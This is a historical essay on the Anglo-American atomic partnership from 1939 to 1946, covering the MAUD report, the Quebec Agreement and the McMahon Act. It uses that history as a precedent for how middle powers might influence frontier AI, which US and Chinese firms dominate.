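# Nuclear-age precedents for smaller powers' influence over a technology led by superpowers

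## Nuclear weapons, frontier AI and the kinds of influence a smaller power can have

The United States and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear weapons for most of the second half of the twentieth century, but other countries helped create the technology and later helped write rules for it. Britain set up the first research project to design an atomic bomb, and Canada supplied uranium and laboratories to the wartime effort. In 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which shut both partners out of most of the results. They regained some influence in other ways over the following decades, while countries that never had a bomb worked on treaties, inspections and ways of detecting tests. Companies in the United States and China now build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so smaller states again face the question of how to influence a technology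 they do not lead.

### How a nuclear weapon works

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but the number of neutrons can vary, and physicists call the variants isotopes. Natural uranium, the form that is mined, is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% of its atoms are the slightly lighter uranium-235.

At the end of 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split a uranium nucleus into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a refugee from Nazism, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy the split released, and Frisch borrowed the name "fission" from biology, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a US Department of Energy history.

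Each fission also releases an average of between two and three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The growth of this chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, as in a nuclear reactor, and grows if k is above 1. A single fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. If k is 2, the eightieth generation alone contains 2⁸⁰ fissions, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. A generation in a bomb takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a microsecond.

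Some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal and cause no fissions. A larger lump loses a smaller share of them, because volume grows faster than surface area. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1. It depends on the purity, density and shape of the metal and on whatever surrounds it, since a suitable casing reflects neutrons back in. In 1941 nobody knew the figure for uranium-235 precisely. Gosling reports that a British committee put it at ten kilograms and an American one at between two and a hundred. Both estimates were far below the tons that physicists had earlier assumed, and they meant that an aircraft could carry the weapon.

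Only some isotopes are fissile, meaning they can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains too little of its fissile isotope, uranium-235, for an explosion, because the surrounding uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons. One route to a bomb is therefore enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need a few per cent, while weapons typically need about 90%. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them by mass, which differs by little more than one per cent. They can send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. They can also push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross more readily, or spin the gas in centrifuges.

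All of these methods are slow and expensive. A laboratory instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram by the magnetic method. During the war, the United States built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, each using a different technique. It took all three to produce enough material for one uranium bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb, 1942-1944*.

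The second route uses plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a reactor, it turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which is also fissile. American experiments in 1941 showed that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to split as uranium-235. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, which scientists at the time expected to be simpler and cheaper than separating isotopes. The difficulty is instead in the reactor, which has to sustain a chain reaction long enough to make a useful quantity of plutonium.

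A reactor can do that with natural uranium if a material called a moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split the rare uranium-235 nuclei. Ordinary water is a moderator, but it also absorbs many neutrons, so reactors that use it need enriched fuel. Heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, absorbs very few. (Very pure graphite also works.) Heavy water is expensive to produce, but a country that has it and uranium can run reactors, and make plutonium in them, without owning an enrichment plant or buying enriched fuel.

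Civil and military uses of nuclear technology overlap because of the physics. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. This overlap is the reason for safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to show that a state is not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons.

### Who led and who followed

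No country had a secure lead at the start of the Second World War. French physicists did some of the most important early work on chain reactions, until Germany occupied France in June 1940. German scientists kept working on fission, but their government never formed a coherent strategy for it. Britain was ahead of the United States for a time but lacked the resources to build a bomb while it was fighting for survival. From 1942 the United States led, and it alone produced a bomb before the war ended. Gosling calls the resulting monopoly short-lived because the Soviet Union first successfully tested a bomb in 1949.

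Britain tested its first nuclear bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, but neither ever held more than several hundred warheads, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands. Canada came out of the Second World War with uranium and reactor expertise but chose not to build a weapon. That made it an early threshold state, meaning one that could build nuclear weapons but has not. Sweden studied building its own bomb for about two decades before giving up the idea.

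All four were secondary powers in this field. A secondary power is a state with scientific, industrial or diplomatic weight that does not lead the technology. The label covers countries in very different positions. In 1940 Britain headed an empire of several hundred million people, while Canada was a dominion of fewer than twelve million. A course open to Britain may have been closed to Canada or Sweden, however capable their scientists were. This limits how far anyone can generalise from the British case, the one historians have studied most closely.

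The more common term, "middle power", is no more precise. Britain's technology secretary, Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, spoke of working with "other so-called middle power nations", which places Britain among them, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) lists the others as France, Germany and Canada. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers in AI, although the European Union is not a state and India has nuclear weapons. The main thing the members of such lists share is that none of them can match the United States or China across the whole range of AI, from chips to finished applications. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) applies that judgement to every middle power.

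### Access, autonomy and rule-making

Influence over a technology can mean at least three things, and a state may have one of them without the others.

Access means being able to use the leader's technology or knowledge. British scientists had it from the end of 1943, when they joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. Four of them became group leaders there. Access can save a country years of work and a lot of money, but the leader grants it and can usually take it back.

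Autonomy is the ability to do without the leader. Canada's later power reactors used heavy water and natural uranium, so Canada could fuel them without American enrichment plants. Autonomy can be partial, as when a country supplies its own fuel but buys its instruments or computers abroad. A state can also run its own reactors for decades without affecting any country's arsenal, so autonomy does not automatically bring influence over what the leader does.

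Rule-making means having a say in the rules that bind the leader or others. In 1958 Ireland, which had no significant nuclear programme, put before the United Nations the proposal that grew into the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits the rest to forgo nuclear weapons. A smaller power will generally find it easier to get a rule that restrains its neighbours than one that restrains the leader, and the leader may want the neighbours restrained anyway.

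For any of the three, the harder test is whether the influence still has an effect after the leader's immediate need has passed. The United States welcomed British physicists and Canadian uranium while it was racing to finish a bomb, but that is weak evidence of lasting influence. How it treated the same partners once the bomb existed is much better evidence. Lasting influence need not be permanent or rest on a treaty, since an informal habit of consulting an ally may outlive the officials who began it. An agreement that the stronger party ignores does not count as lasting influence, even if it remains formally in force.

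However influence is defined, the evidence for it is hard to interpret, because a leading power sometimes does what a smaller state asks only because it had already decided to. Cases are more convincing when the leading power first refused and then changed course, or accepted a disadvantage it had tried to avoid.

### Frontier AI in December 2026

American companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies are a few months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, led the publicly available models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Ownership of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run these models,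 is also concentrated. Kendall said in April 2026 that five companies, all American, controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year before. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, though its figures show a slower rise, from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. The ownership figures rest on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so a difference of a point or two means little. The gap between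 the leaders and the rest is far larger than any such error. Brookings expects the same five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI.

### The competing views

People disagree about why the influence of secondary powers lasted or failed in the nuclear case, and one country's history can support more than one view. The bleakest view is that a leader drops its partners once it no longer needs them, as the United States did in 1946. A second is that a country can regain access by building the technology itself, because the leader then has more reason to share. A third is that scarce inputs, such as uranium or rare skills, earn their owner a place that good relations alone would not. People who distrust any place that depends on the leader's consent argue for an independent technology, even a less advanced one. Others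 hold that rules, technical expertise and prohibitions last longest, because they can keep working after the bargain that produced them has lost its original purpose. The last view is that the precedents do not apply to frontier AI, because software from private companies is too unlike a weapon that governments built from scarce metal.

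## Britain's early lead in atomic research and how it was lost, 1939–1943

In September 1941 Britain became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, and for a few months its scientists understood how to do so better than the Americans did. By the end of 1942 the American project was many times larger. In January 1943 American officials cut off most of the information they had been sharing with Britain. Historians disagree about whether better decisions in London could have prevented this.

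### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass, about 40 tonnes, or 12 with a reflecting casing. Reed notes in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* that the calculation was for uranium oxide with the natural mix of isotopes. Later that year Rudolf Peierls, a theorist from Berlin working at the University of Birmingham, published a general formula for the critical mass of a pure fissile isotope, but he put no numbers into it because the data were too poor.

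Around February 1940 Otto Frisch asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), they made rough guesses at the missing data and calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams. They were free to work on the question partly because the authorities kept them, as enemy aliens, away from radar but thought nuclear physics less sensitive.

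The gap between tonnes and grams came mainly from the change from ordinary uranium to pure uranium-235. Some physicists had tried to get a chain reaction in ordinary uranium by adding water to slow the neutrons. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explained why this method could never make a bomb. A slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a uranium nucleus. In that time the uranium would heat up, expand and let the neutrons escape, after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. Pure uranium-235 needs no water, because fast neutrons split it too. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the number of neutrons would then grow by a factor of 2.7 every four billionths of a second, releasing much of the energy before the metal flew apart.

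Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass in only a few steps. A nucleus's cross-section, σ, is the effective target area it presents to a neutron. If a cubic centimetre of metal contains N nuclei, a neutron travels an average distance of λ = 1/(Nσ) before it hits one. Frisch and Peierls took σ to be 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns), which made λ 2.6 centimetres. They also assumed that almost every collision caused a fission and that each fission released 2.3 neutrons. Peierls's formula then gave a critical radius of 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimetres, and a uranium sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

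The fission cross-section that Frisch and Peierls used was far too large. The best value today is about 1.2 barns, and the critical mass of a bare sphere is about 46 kilograms. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suggests that the error came from a measurement in Paris that counted every kind of collision in natural uranium, not only fissions. With a smaller cross-section, neutrons travel further between fissions, so the sphere has to be bigger. Correcting the cross-section alone would multiply the radius by about eight and the mass by more than 500. However, Frisch and Peierls had also ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them. This bouncing keeps neutrons inside the metal for longer. The two mistakes partly cancelled, so the true mass is nearly 80 times their estimate.

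Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the figure a gross underestimate. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) agrees that it was far too low but judges the analysis fundamentally sound. That seems fair, since an aircraft can also carry the modern figure of 46 kilograms. The error mattered more for production. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. With the modern figure, the same plant would need more than a year to produce one bare critical mass. A correct estimate might have been received less enthusiastically in 1940.

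### The MAUD report

Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed the Birmingham physics department, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, the government's chief adviser on the science of air defence. Tizard asked the physicist G. P. Thomson to form a committee, code-named MAUD. Its members included James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He noticed that an American measurement published in 1939 implied a much smaller cross-section than 10 barns, and started a programme at Liverpool to measure it properly. By the summer of 1941 the committee estimated that the critical mass was most likely 9 kilograms. Its pessimistic estimate of 43 kilograms was almost right.

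In its final report that July, the MAUD Committee (1941) concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. A bomb with about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. A porous-barrier plant could make a kilogram of the isotope a day, enough for three bombs a month, and would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale and that it was already having trouble finding enough scientists. It asked for the highest priority for the work and more collaboration with the United States.

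The committee's estimates of cost and time were much too optimistic. British officials later estimated that construction alone of a plant with the same output would cost up to £50 million in wartime Britain, ten times the committee's figure. In the autumn of 1941, ministers had only the lower figure. Winston Churchill was content with existing explosives but did not want to stand in the way of better ones, so he approved the project. The government named it Tube Alloys to disguise its purpose. Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries directed it, and Sir John Anderson was the minister responsible.

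### How the British findings reached the United States

Churchill had been reluctant to give away scientific secrets without getting something definite in return, but in the autumn of 1940 he let Tizard take a large collection of them to Washington in the hope of American help. John Cockcroft, who travelled with Tizard, briefed American scientists on Britain's uranium work and found their project smaller and less advanced.

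In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, received a discouraging review of uranium from the US National Academy of Sciences. A few days later London sent him a draft of the MAUD report, which Gosling treats as the turning point. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes the first American reaction as more ambivalent, with Bush and his colleague James Conant still wondering whether to continue at all.

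Oliphant flew to the United States in August, officially to discuss radar, and learned that the British findings had not reached several of the physicists who most needed them. He told the American uranium committee what the British had concluded, and in September he showed the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Lee (2022) recounts in *Crucial?* that he did this without official authority. The refugee physicist Leo Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for meddling foreigners and award the first to Oliphant. Lawrence raised the matter with Conant and others. On 9 October Bush briefed President Roosevelt, using British data, and on 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that fission bombs might come to dominate warfare within a few years.

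The Americans had other reasons to move in the same direction, including their own experiments on plutonium and the growing likelihood of war. The British work probably brought their decision forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

### The offer and the cut-off

Bush and Conant suggested a combined project in August 1941, but British officials did not reply. On 11 October, two days after Bush briefed him, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill and proposed that they discuss the subject so that their efforts "may be coordinated or even jointly conducted". Lee reads this as an offer of collaboration, conceivably on equal terms.

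In November the head of the American scientific office in London raised cooperation with Anderson and with Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Churchill. They put him off, saying they were worried about American security, though Soviet spies had already penetrated the British project. Cherwell had a deeper objection. Shortly before the committee finished its report, he had warned Churchill that whoever owned a separation plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. He did not want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. Churchill took two months to answer Roosevelt, then replied coolly that he and his advisers were considering the matter.

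The American project accelerated after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. British scientists who visited early in 1942 found that the Americans were already overtaking them. In June Churchill proposed to Roosevelt that their countries pool all their information and work as equals. He left believing they had agreed, but neither man put it in writing. On 30 July Anderson, who had been reluctant to join forces the previous November, told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the two projects should merge while Britain still had something to contribute.

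By then the US Army was taking control of the American project. General Leslie Groves, who took command in September 1942, wanted each group of scientists to know only what its own work required, and he did not much like the British. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought the United States was doing nine-tenths of the work and saw no reason to share more than it had to. Other officials suspected that Britain wanted the research for its industries after the war. In December Roosevelt agreed to restrict the exchange, even if it meant some delay to the American project.

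Under a new rule set out in a January 1943 memorandum, the British and Canadians would receive information only in areas where their own work helped the project. Britain stopped sending reports and scientists in protest, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. In a telegram of 16 February, which the State Department later published, Churchill complained that the American War Department wanted British results while refusing to give any of its own. He and his ministers kept asking for a change of policy until the summer. Exchange resumed only under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943.

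### The difference in scale

While the British were pressing for equal terms, American research spending had reached about twenty times the British figure, and the gap in plant was even wider.

| | Tube Alloys | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | About £430,000 a year | About £8.75 million |
| Plant on order | Separation units worth £150,000 | Construction contracts worth £100 million |
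| Workers for production plants | 20,000 needed, by a British estimate; plants never built | About 75,000 at Oak Ridge and 51,000 at Hanford at their peaks |

Lee's American staff figures cover the two main production sites later in the war, so they overstate the difference at the moment of the cut-off. The British estimate dates from the cut-off itself, when officials considered going on alone. Besides the 20,000 workers, many of them highly skilled, they expected to need half a million tons of steel and 500,000 kilowatts of electricity. A plutonium reactor would have to be built in Canada and might take five years. The officials agreed unanimously that Britain should first approach the Americans again.

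### A wasted lead, or a lead only in ideas

Lee counts the failure to take up Roosevelt's offer among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the United States. Britain received three approaches in about four months and accepted none. Brown attributes this to overconfidence. The British knew they were ahead in the science, and their habit of thinking as an imperial power kept them from seeing how much poorer they were. Oliphant, who had seen American laboratories, was one of the few who understood what the United States could do.

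Brown also provides some of the best evidence that Britain had little lead to waste. A year after the MAUD report, he writes, Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled labour for even a pilot separation plant, and Anderson told Churchill that full-scale construction was out of the question in wartime. On this reading, Britain led in calculations and laboratory measurements but had no prospect of turning them into a bomb during the war. American output supports this, since even the three plants at Oak Ridge, out of reach of German bombers, had produced enough uranium for only one bomb by August 1945.

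Strong evidence that Britain could not have built a bomb during the war makes its slow reply to Roosevelt look worse. Cherwell's wish to avoid depending on the Americans made sense only if Britain could build its own plant. Otherwise, its best course was to trade its knowledge while the Americans still needed it. That knowledge was already losing value by October 1941, because Britain had given the Americans the main conclusions, through the MAUD report and Oliphant, without asking for anything in exchange.

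Ministers in London did not know all this in the autumn of 1941. Their scientists had told them that a plant would cost £5 million and that a bomb could be ready in two years, and the United States was still neutral. Their cautious answer was an understandable mistake. The delay in the first half of 1942 is harder to defend, because the two countries were by then allies and British visitors had seen the American project growing.

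### What an agreement in 1941 could have secured

Britain might have got better commercial terms from an agreement in October 1941. The preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) refers to the far greater expense that had fallen on the United States. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* quotes a clause that used this burden to justify letting the American side set the terms on which Britain would share in any postwar industrial benefits. The Americans could not have made that argument in October 1941, when they had spent very little. They might still have made it later, once they were paying for nearly all the plants, and asked to reopen the bargain.

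An early agreement could also have kept information flowing through 1942 and the first half of 1943, while American engineers were designing their factories. It would have needed to be more definite than Roosevelt's letter, which proposed a conversation without terms. Roosevelt reached a loose understanding with Churchill in June 1942, but within about six months American officials had persuaded him to restrict the exchange. A written text and a joint committee, set up before the army took over, would have been harder to ignore.

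A deal in 1941 is much less likely to have protected Britain after the war. Roosevelt would almost certainly have made it in secret and without Congress, as he did with the 1943 agreement, and the McMahon Act of 1946 would have overridden it too. But Congress could not have taken back experience. If British engineers had spent an extra year or more working on the American plants, they would have gone home knowing much more about how to build their own.

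## The view that partners are dropped once they are not needed: the Quebec Agreement and the McMahon Act

On the bleakest of the competing views, a leading power shares a technology with its partners only while it needs them, whatever it has promised. The best evidence for this view comes from Anglo-American atomic relations between 1943 and 1946. The Quebec Agreement, signed in August 1943, gave Britain a say in how the bomb would be used. Three years later, the American McMahon Act made it a crime to give the British nuclear information, even about civil uses.

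### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement at their conference in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Lee describes it as part of a bargain in which Churchill accepted American command of the Normandy landings and Roosevelt reopened the atomic exchange. Bush and Conant had reviewed the British draft and allowed nothing that contradicted existing American rules on information.

In the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other. Neither could use it against anyone else, or give third parties any information about the project, without the other's consent. In 1944 American officials discovered that the British had privately promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain broke its promise.

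The agreement let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. Churchill gave up any commercial interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". He had told American officials in July that Britain wanted the knowledge for weapons, not for profit, and he regarded this concession as necessary to get it.

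The final clause of the Quebec Agreement set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members (Stimson, Bush and Conant), two British and one Canadian, although Canada did not sign the agreement. The committee was to agree a programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement's meaning. The governments kept control over it, and the text contained no voting rule. Committee members and their technical advisers could exchange all information, and scientists working on the same subject in the two countries could expect "full and effective" exchange. The British most needed to learn about the design, construction and running of large plants, but for these the agreement provided only for whatever arrangements would help to finish the bomb soonest.

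The agreement's promises about use and secrecy had no time limit, but its promises about exchange were meant only to help finish the bomb. The text therefore gave Britain no clear right to American knowledge after the war, and it was vague enough for General Groves to keep rationing information. Chadwick, Peierls and two colleagues reached Washington on the day of the signing, found that nobody would talk to them until the committee had set the rules, and went home. The new procedures took effect only in mid-December. The committee met only eight times in two years, and Stimson learned on the morning of its first meeting that he was its chairman.

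### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Churchill got a better promise in September 1944. After a second conference in Quebec, he visited Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, where the two men initialled a short record of their conversation, known as the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. They rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control of it. They also agreed to continue "full collaboration" on both weapons and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, which, on paper, neither government could end alone.

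Hardly anyone in Washington knew about this accord. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush complained that he had no warning before Roosevelt discussed postwar relations with Britain in front of Lord Cherwell, and so had no chance to say what he thought American policy should be. Brown writes that Roosevelt told no one in his government about the accord. That may be slightly too strong, since a note on the British copy mentions another copy that Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, was to pass to Cherwell.

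After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find the American copy of the text. Stimson asked the British for one, and *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* explained that a trusted officer had flown out with a photograph of it. Groves still doubted that the document was genuine. The American copy was found many years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently misfiled by someone who thought "Tube Alloys" had something to do with naval guns or boiler tubes.

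### The British mission

Chadwick led the British scientists who joined the American project. He gave up hope of a separate British bomb during the war and tried to meet every American request for help, so ministers in London had to pull people out of other war work. Akers took a team to New York to help with the porous-barrier plant. Oliphant led another at Berkeley, where he acted as deputy director of the laboratory developing magnetic separation.

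At Los Alamos the mission never had more than about 30 scientists. Lee names six who led research groups, rather than the usual four. One of the six was Frisch, whose "Dragon's Tail" experiment helped establish exactly how much enriched uranium the uranium bomb needed. This was one reason the Americans could use that bomb without testing it first. Geoffrey Taylor's work on shaped explosive charges helped the laboratory understand implosion, in which explosives squeeze plutonium inward until it becomes critical. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, belonged to a group of five that advised on the direction of the whole programme, and was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese targets.

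The mission did not see the whole project, and under Groves's secrecy rules each scientist went home knowing only parts of it. Groves also refused to give the joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal data from the plutonium reactors at Hanford or any information about plutonium chemistry.

### From "crucial" to "practically nil"

The official history of the Manhattan Project, quoted by Lee, calls the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering side "practically nil". The Smyth Report, the American government's 1945 account, hardly mentioned Britain. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (Attlee and Churchill, 1945), which the British government released on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, described Britain's part in the work. Some people in Britain went further and claimed that British scientists had invented the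 bomb.

Groves gave conflicting accounts of how much the British contributed. In August 1945 he thanked Chadwick's team for "their own great contributions to the success of our project". In his memoirs, almost two decades later, he could not recall any direct British contribution to that success and called the British merely "helpful". Neither remark is strong evidence, because a letter of thanks is bound to be generous and Groves had never wanted to share the project.

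Britain's contribution to the bomb was small in scale but arguably important because it saved time. The United States spent more than $2 billion and built almost all the plants, while the British mission hardly reached a hundred people across all sites. The MAUD report, however, probably brought forward the American decision to build a bomb, and several members of the mission solved problems that were holding up the design or could have done so. Lee concludes that the Americans would have built a bomb before Germany without any British help, but she doubts that it would necessarily have been ready by August 1945. Both conclusions are plausible, although nobody can say how many weeks or months the British saved.

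How much time British help saved the Americans matters less to this view than the heated argument about it suggests. Even if it saved them a year, it gave them no reason to share anything in 1946, when they already had the bomb.

### British consent to the use of the bomb

The United States did obtain British consent before it bombed Japan. The Combined Policy Committee (1945) met at the Pentagon on 4 July, twelve days before the first atomic test. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson reported that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and added that Churchill might wish to discuss it with Truman when they met in Berlin. The committee took note of this, and the recorded consent contained no conditions about targets, timing or a warning.

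It is hard to call this a veto. The British and American governments wanted the same thing, so nobody found out what would have happened if Britain had refused. Britain could not physically have stopped the attack. It could have threatened to end the partnership, but it valued the partnership more than the Americans did.

American politicians nevertheless took the clause seriously. It was the one part of the agreement that had troubled Stimson in 1943. Members of Congress were furious when they heard about it in 1947, and they pressed Truman to get rid of it. Britain's right to be asked carried some political weight, but it did not last long. Brown recounts that Attlee went to Washington during the Korean War to seek reassurance about the bomb, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had to restrain Truman from promising to obtain British consent.

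### The promise of November 1945

When the war ended, the Americans told the British that the supply of information must stop until the two governments had made new arrangements. By then, both leaders who had made the wartime agreements had been replaced, Roosevelt by Truman, and Churchill by Clement Attlee after the general election of July 1945.

Attlee went to Washington in November to restore the exchange. On 15 November he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, publicly called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In a private memorandum signed the next day, they expressed their desire for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" and asked the Combined Policy Committee to recommend how to arrange it. On 4 December the new Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, explained to the committee that the three leaders had not had time to write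 a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement.

Groves and Sir John Anderson, who was advising Attlee, also signed a longer paper to guide the committee. It limited "full and effective" cooperation to basic scientific research and left cooperation on plants to arrangements that both sides found useful. It also replaced the requirement for consent before using the bomb with a requirement for consultation. The British had accepted a much narrower text at almost the same time as the broad promise.

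A subcommittee of the Combined Policy Committee then drafted a new agreement that would have given each country the information it needed for its own programme. Arneson describes how the talks broke down. The American members pointed out that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires states to register their agreements with the organisation, and a public atomic deal between three countries might wreck the negotiations on international control. Meanwhile Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials disliked the idea of helping to build them in a country so exposed to attack. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead of signing a new agreement. The Americans refused, and the Canadian member supported them.

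Attlee protested to Truman that "full and effective" cooperation could not mean less than a full exchange of information. In his reply of 20 April, which he quotes in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman said nobody had told him that the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build another atomic plant. If anyone had, he wrote, "I would not have signed the memorandum". He also thought it would look bad to have made such a deal the morning after proposing international control.

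Attlee asked Mackenzie King to support his interpretation. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) reported that King had declined. The Canadian embassy instead sent a letter saying that Canada had always given the Americans full information about its own work, and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River laboratory. In June Attlee tried again with a long cable. He argued that Britain had left the atomic plants to the Americans and concentrated on radar and jet engines, believing it would have free use of what they learned. He asked why the two countries should "abandon all further pooling of information" when they were still cooperating over raw materials. Truman put off answering because Congress was about to pass a law on the subject.

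### The McMahon Act

The McMahon Act began as a plan to move the American atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 Truman (1946) told him that the new commission should be able to carry out international agreements, including any on sharing information.

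That same month the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. The defector Igor Gouzenko had revealed it the previous autumn, and Truman, Attlee and King already knew about it when they met in November. The case led to the imprisonment of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory. Brown shows how the case helped those in Washington who wanted tighter secrecy. The heading of the bill's section on information changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

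Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. It created a category of "restricted data" that covered civil as well as military information, including how to produce material for bombs. Sharing such data could carry the death penalty. The Act ruled out any exchange with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against military use were in place. It made no exception for wartime allies. British scientists still working at Los Alamos lost access to its documents, including papers they had written only days before.

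Britain had by then received much less than it had been promised.

| What the United States promised | What Britain received |
|---|---|
| No use of the bomb against others without British consent (1943) | The right to be asked in July 1945; a new agreement ended the rule in 1948 |
| Full exchange in scientific research (1943) | Wide access at Los Alamos, which the Act ended |
| Exchange on large plants where it would speed the bomb (1943) | A part in the work on enrichment, but no Hanford data for the Montreal laboratory |
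| Full collaboration after Japan's defeat (1944) | A halt to information when the war ended |
| "Full and effective" cooperation (1945) | Continued joint buying of uranium, but no help with plants |

### Why the exchange ended

American self-interest explains the timing best. The flow of information stopped when the war ended, months before Congress passed the McMahon Act, and Truman refused Attlee's request more than three months before he signed it. In a thesis cited by Lee, Geoffrey Skinner goes further, arguing that the Americans had wanted a monopoly ever since a bomb began to look feasible and that the Act only wrote into law what they were already doing.

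Self-interest also explains what the United States chose to keep. In 1944 the partners had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium jointly. Groves (1945), the Trust's chairman, calculated that they controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing it. The British Empire also held 60% of the large lower-grade deposits that could soon come into use. In February 1947 Acheson assured the Combined Policy Committee (1947) that the Act would not, for the time being, affect this joint buying. The United States therefore kept the cooperation it needed after withdrawing the help Britain wanted. If this is the right explanation, a smaller partner should keep control of something the leader will still want after the first project ends, and supply it only in exchange for what the smaller partner wants. Britain, by contrast, had dealt with uranium and information in separate agreements.

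The Quebec Agreement fits this explanation less well. By early 1943 Bush and Conant wanted British help in only a few areas, yet Roosevelt reopened a wider exchange and then promised to continue it after the war. He got something in return, but gave more than his officials thought necessary. The promise depended heavily on Roosevelt personally, and Truman did not feel bound by Roosevelt's reading of it.

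A more sympathetic explanation is that Congress did not know it was overriding an agreement. The administration did not tell members of Congress's atomic energy committee about the Quebec Agreement until May 1947, nine months after the Act became law, when it gave them an oral summary. According to Hansard (1954), Churchill told the House of Commons that he had shown McMahon the document in January 1952. The agreement was not completely secret, however. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the British MP Raymond Blackburn had alleged a secret deal at Quebec before Attlee's visit to Washington in November 1945.

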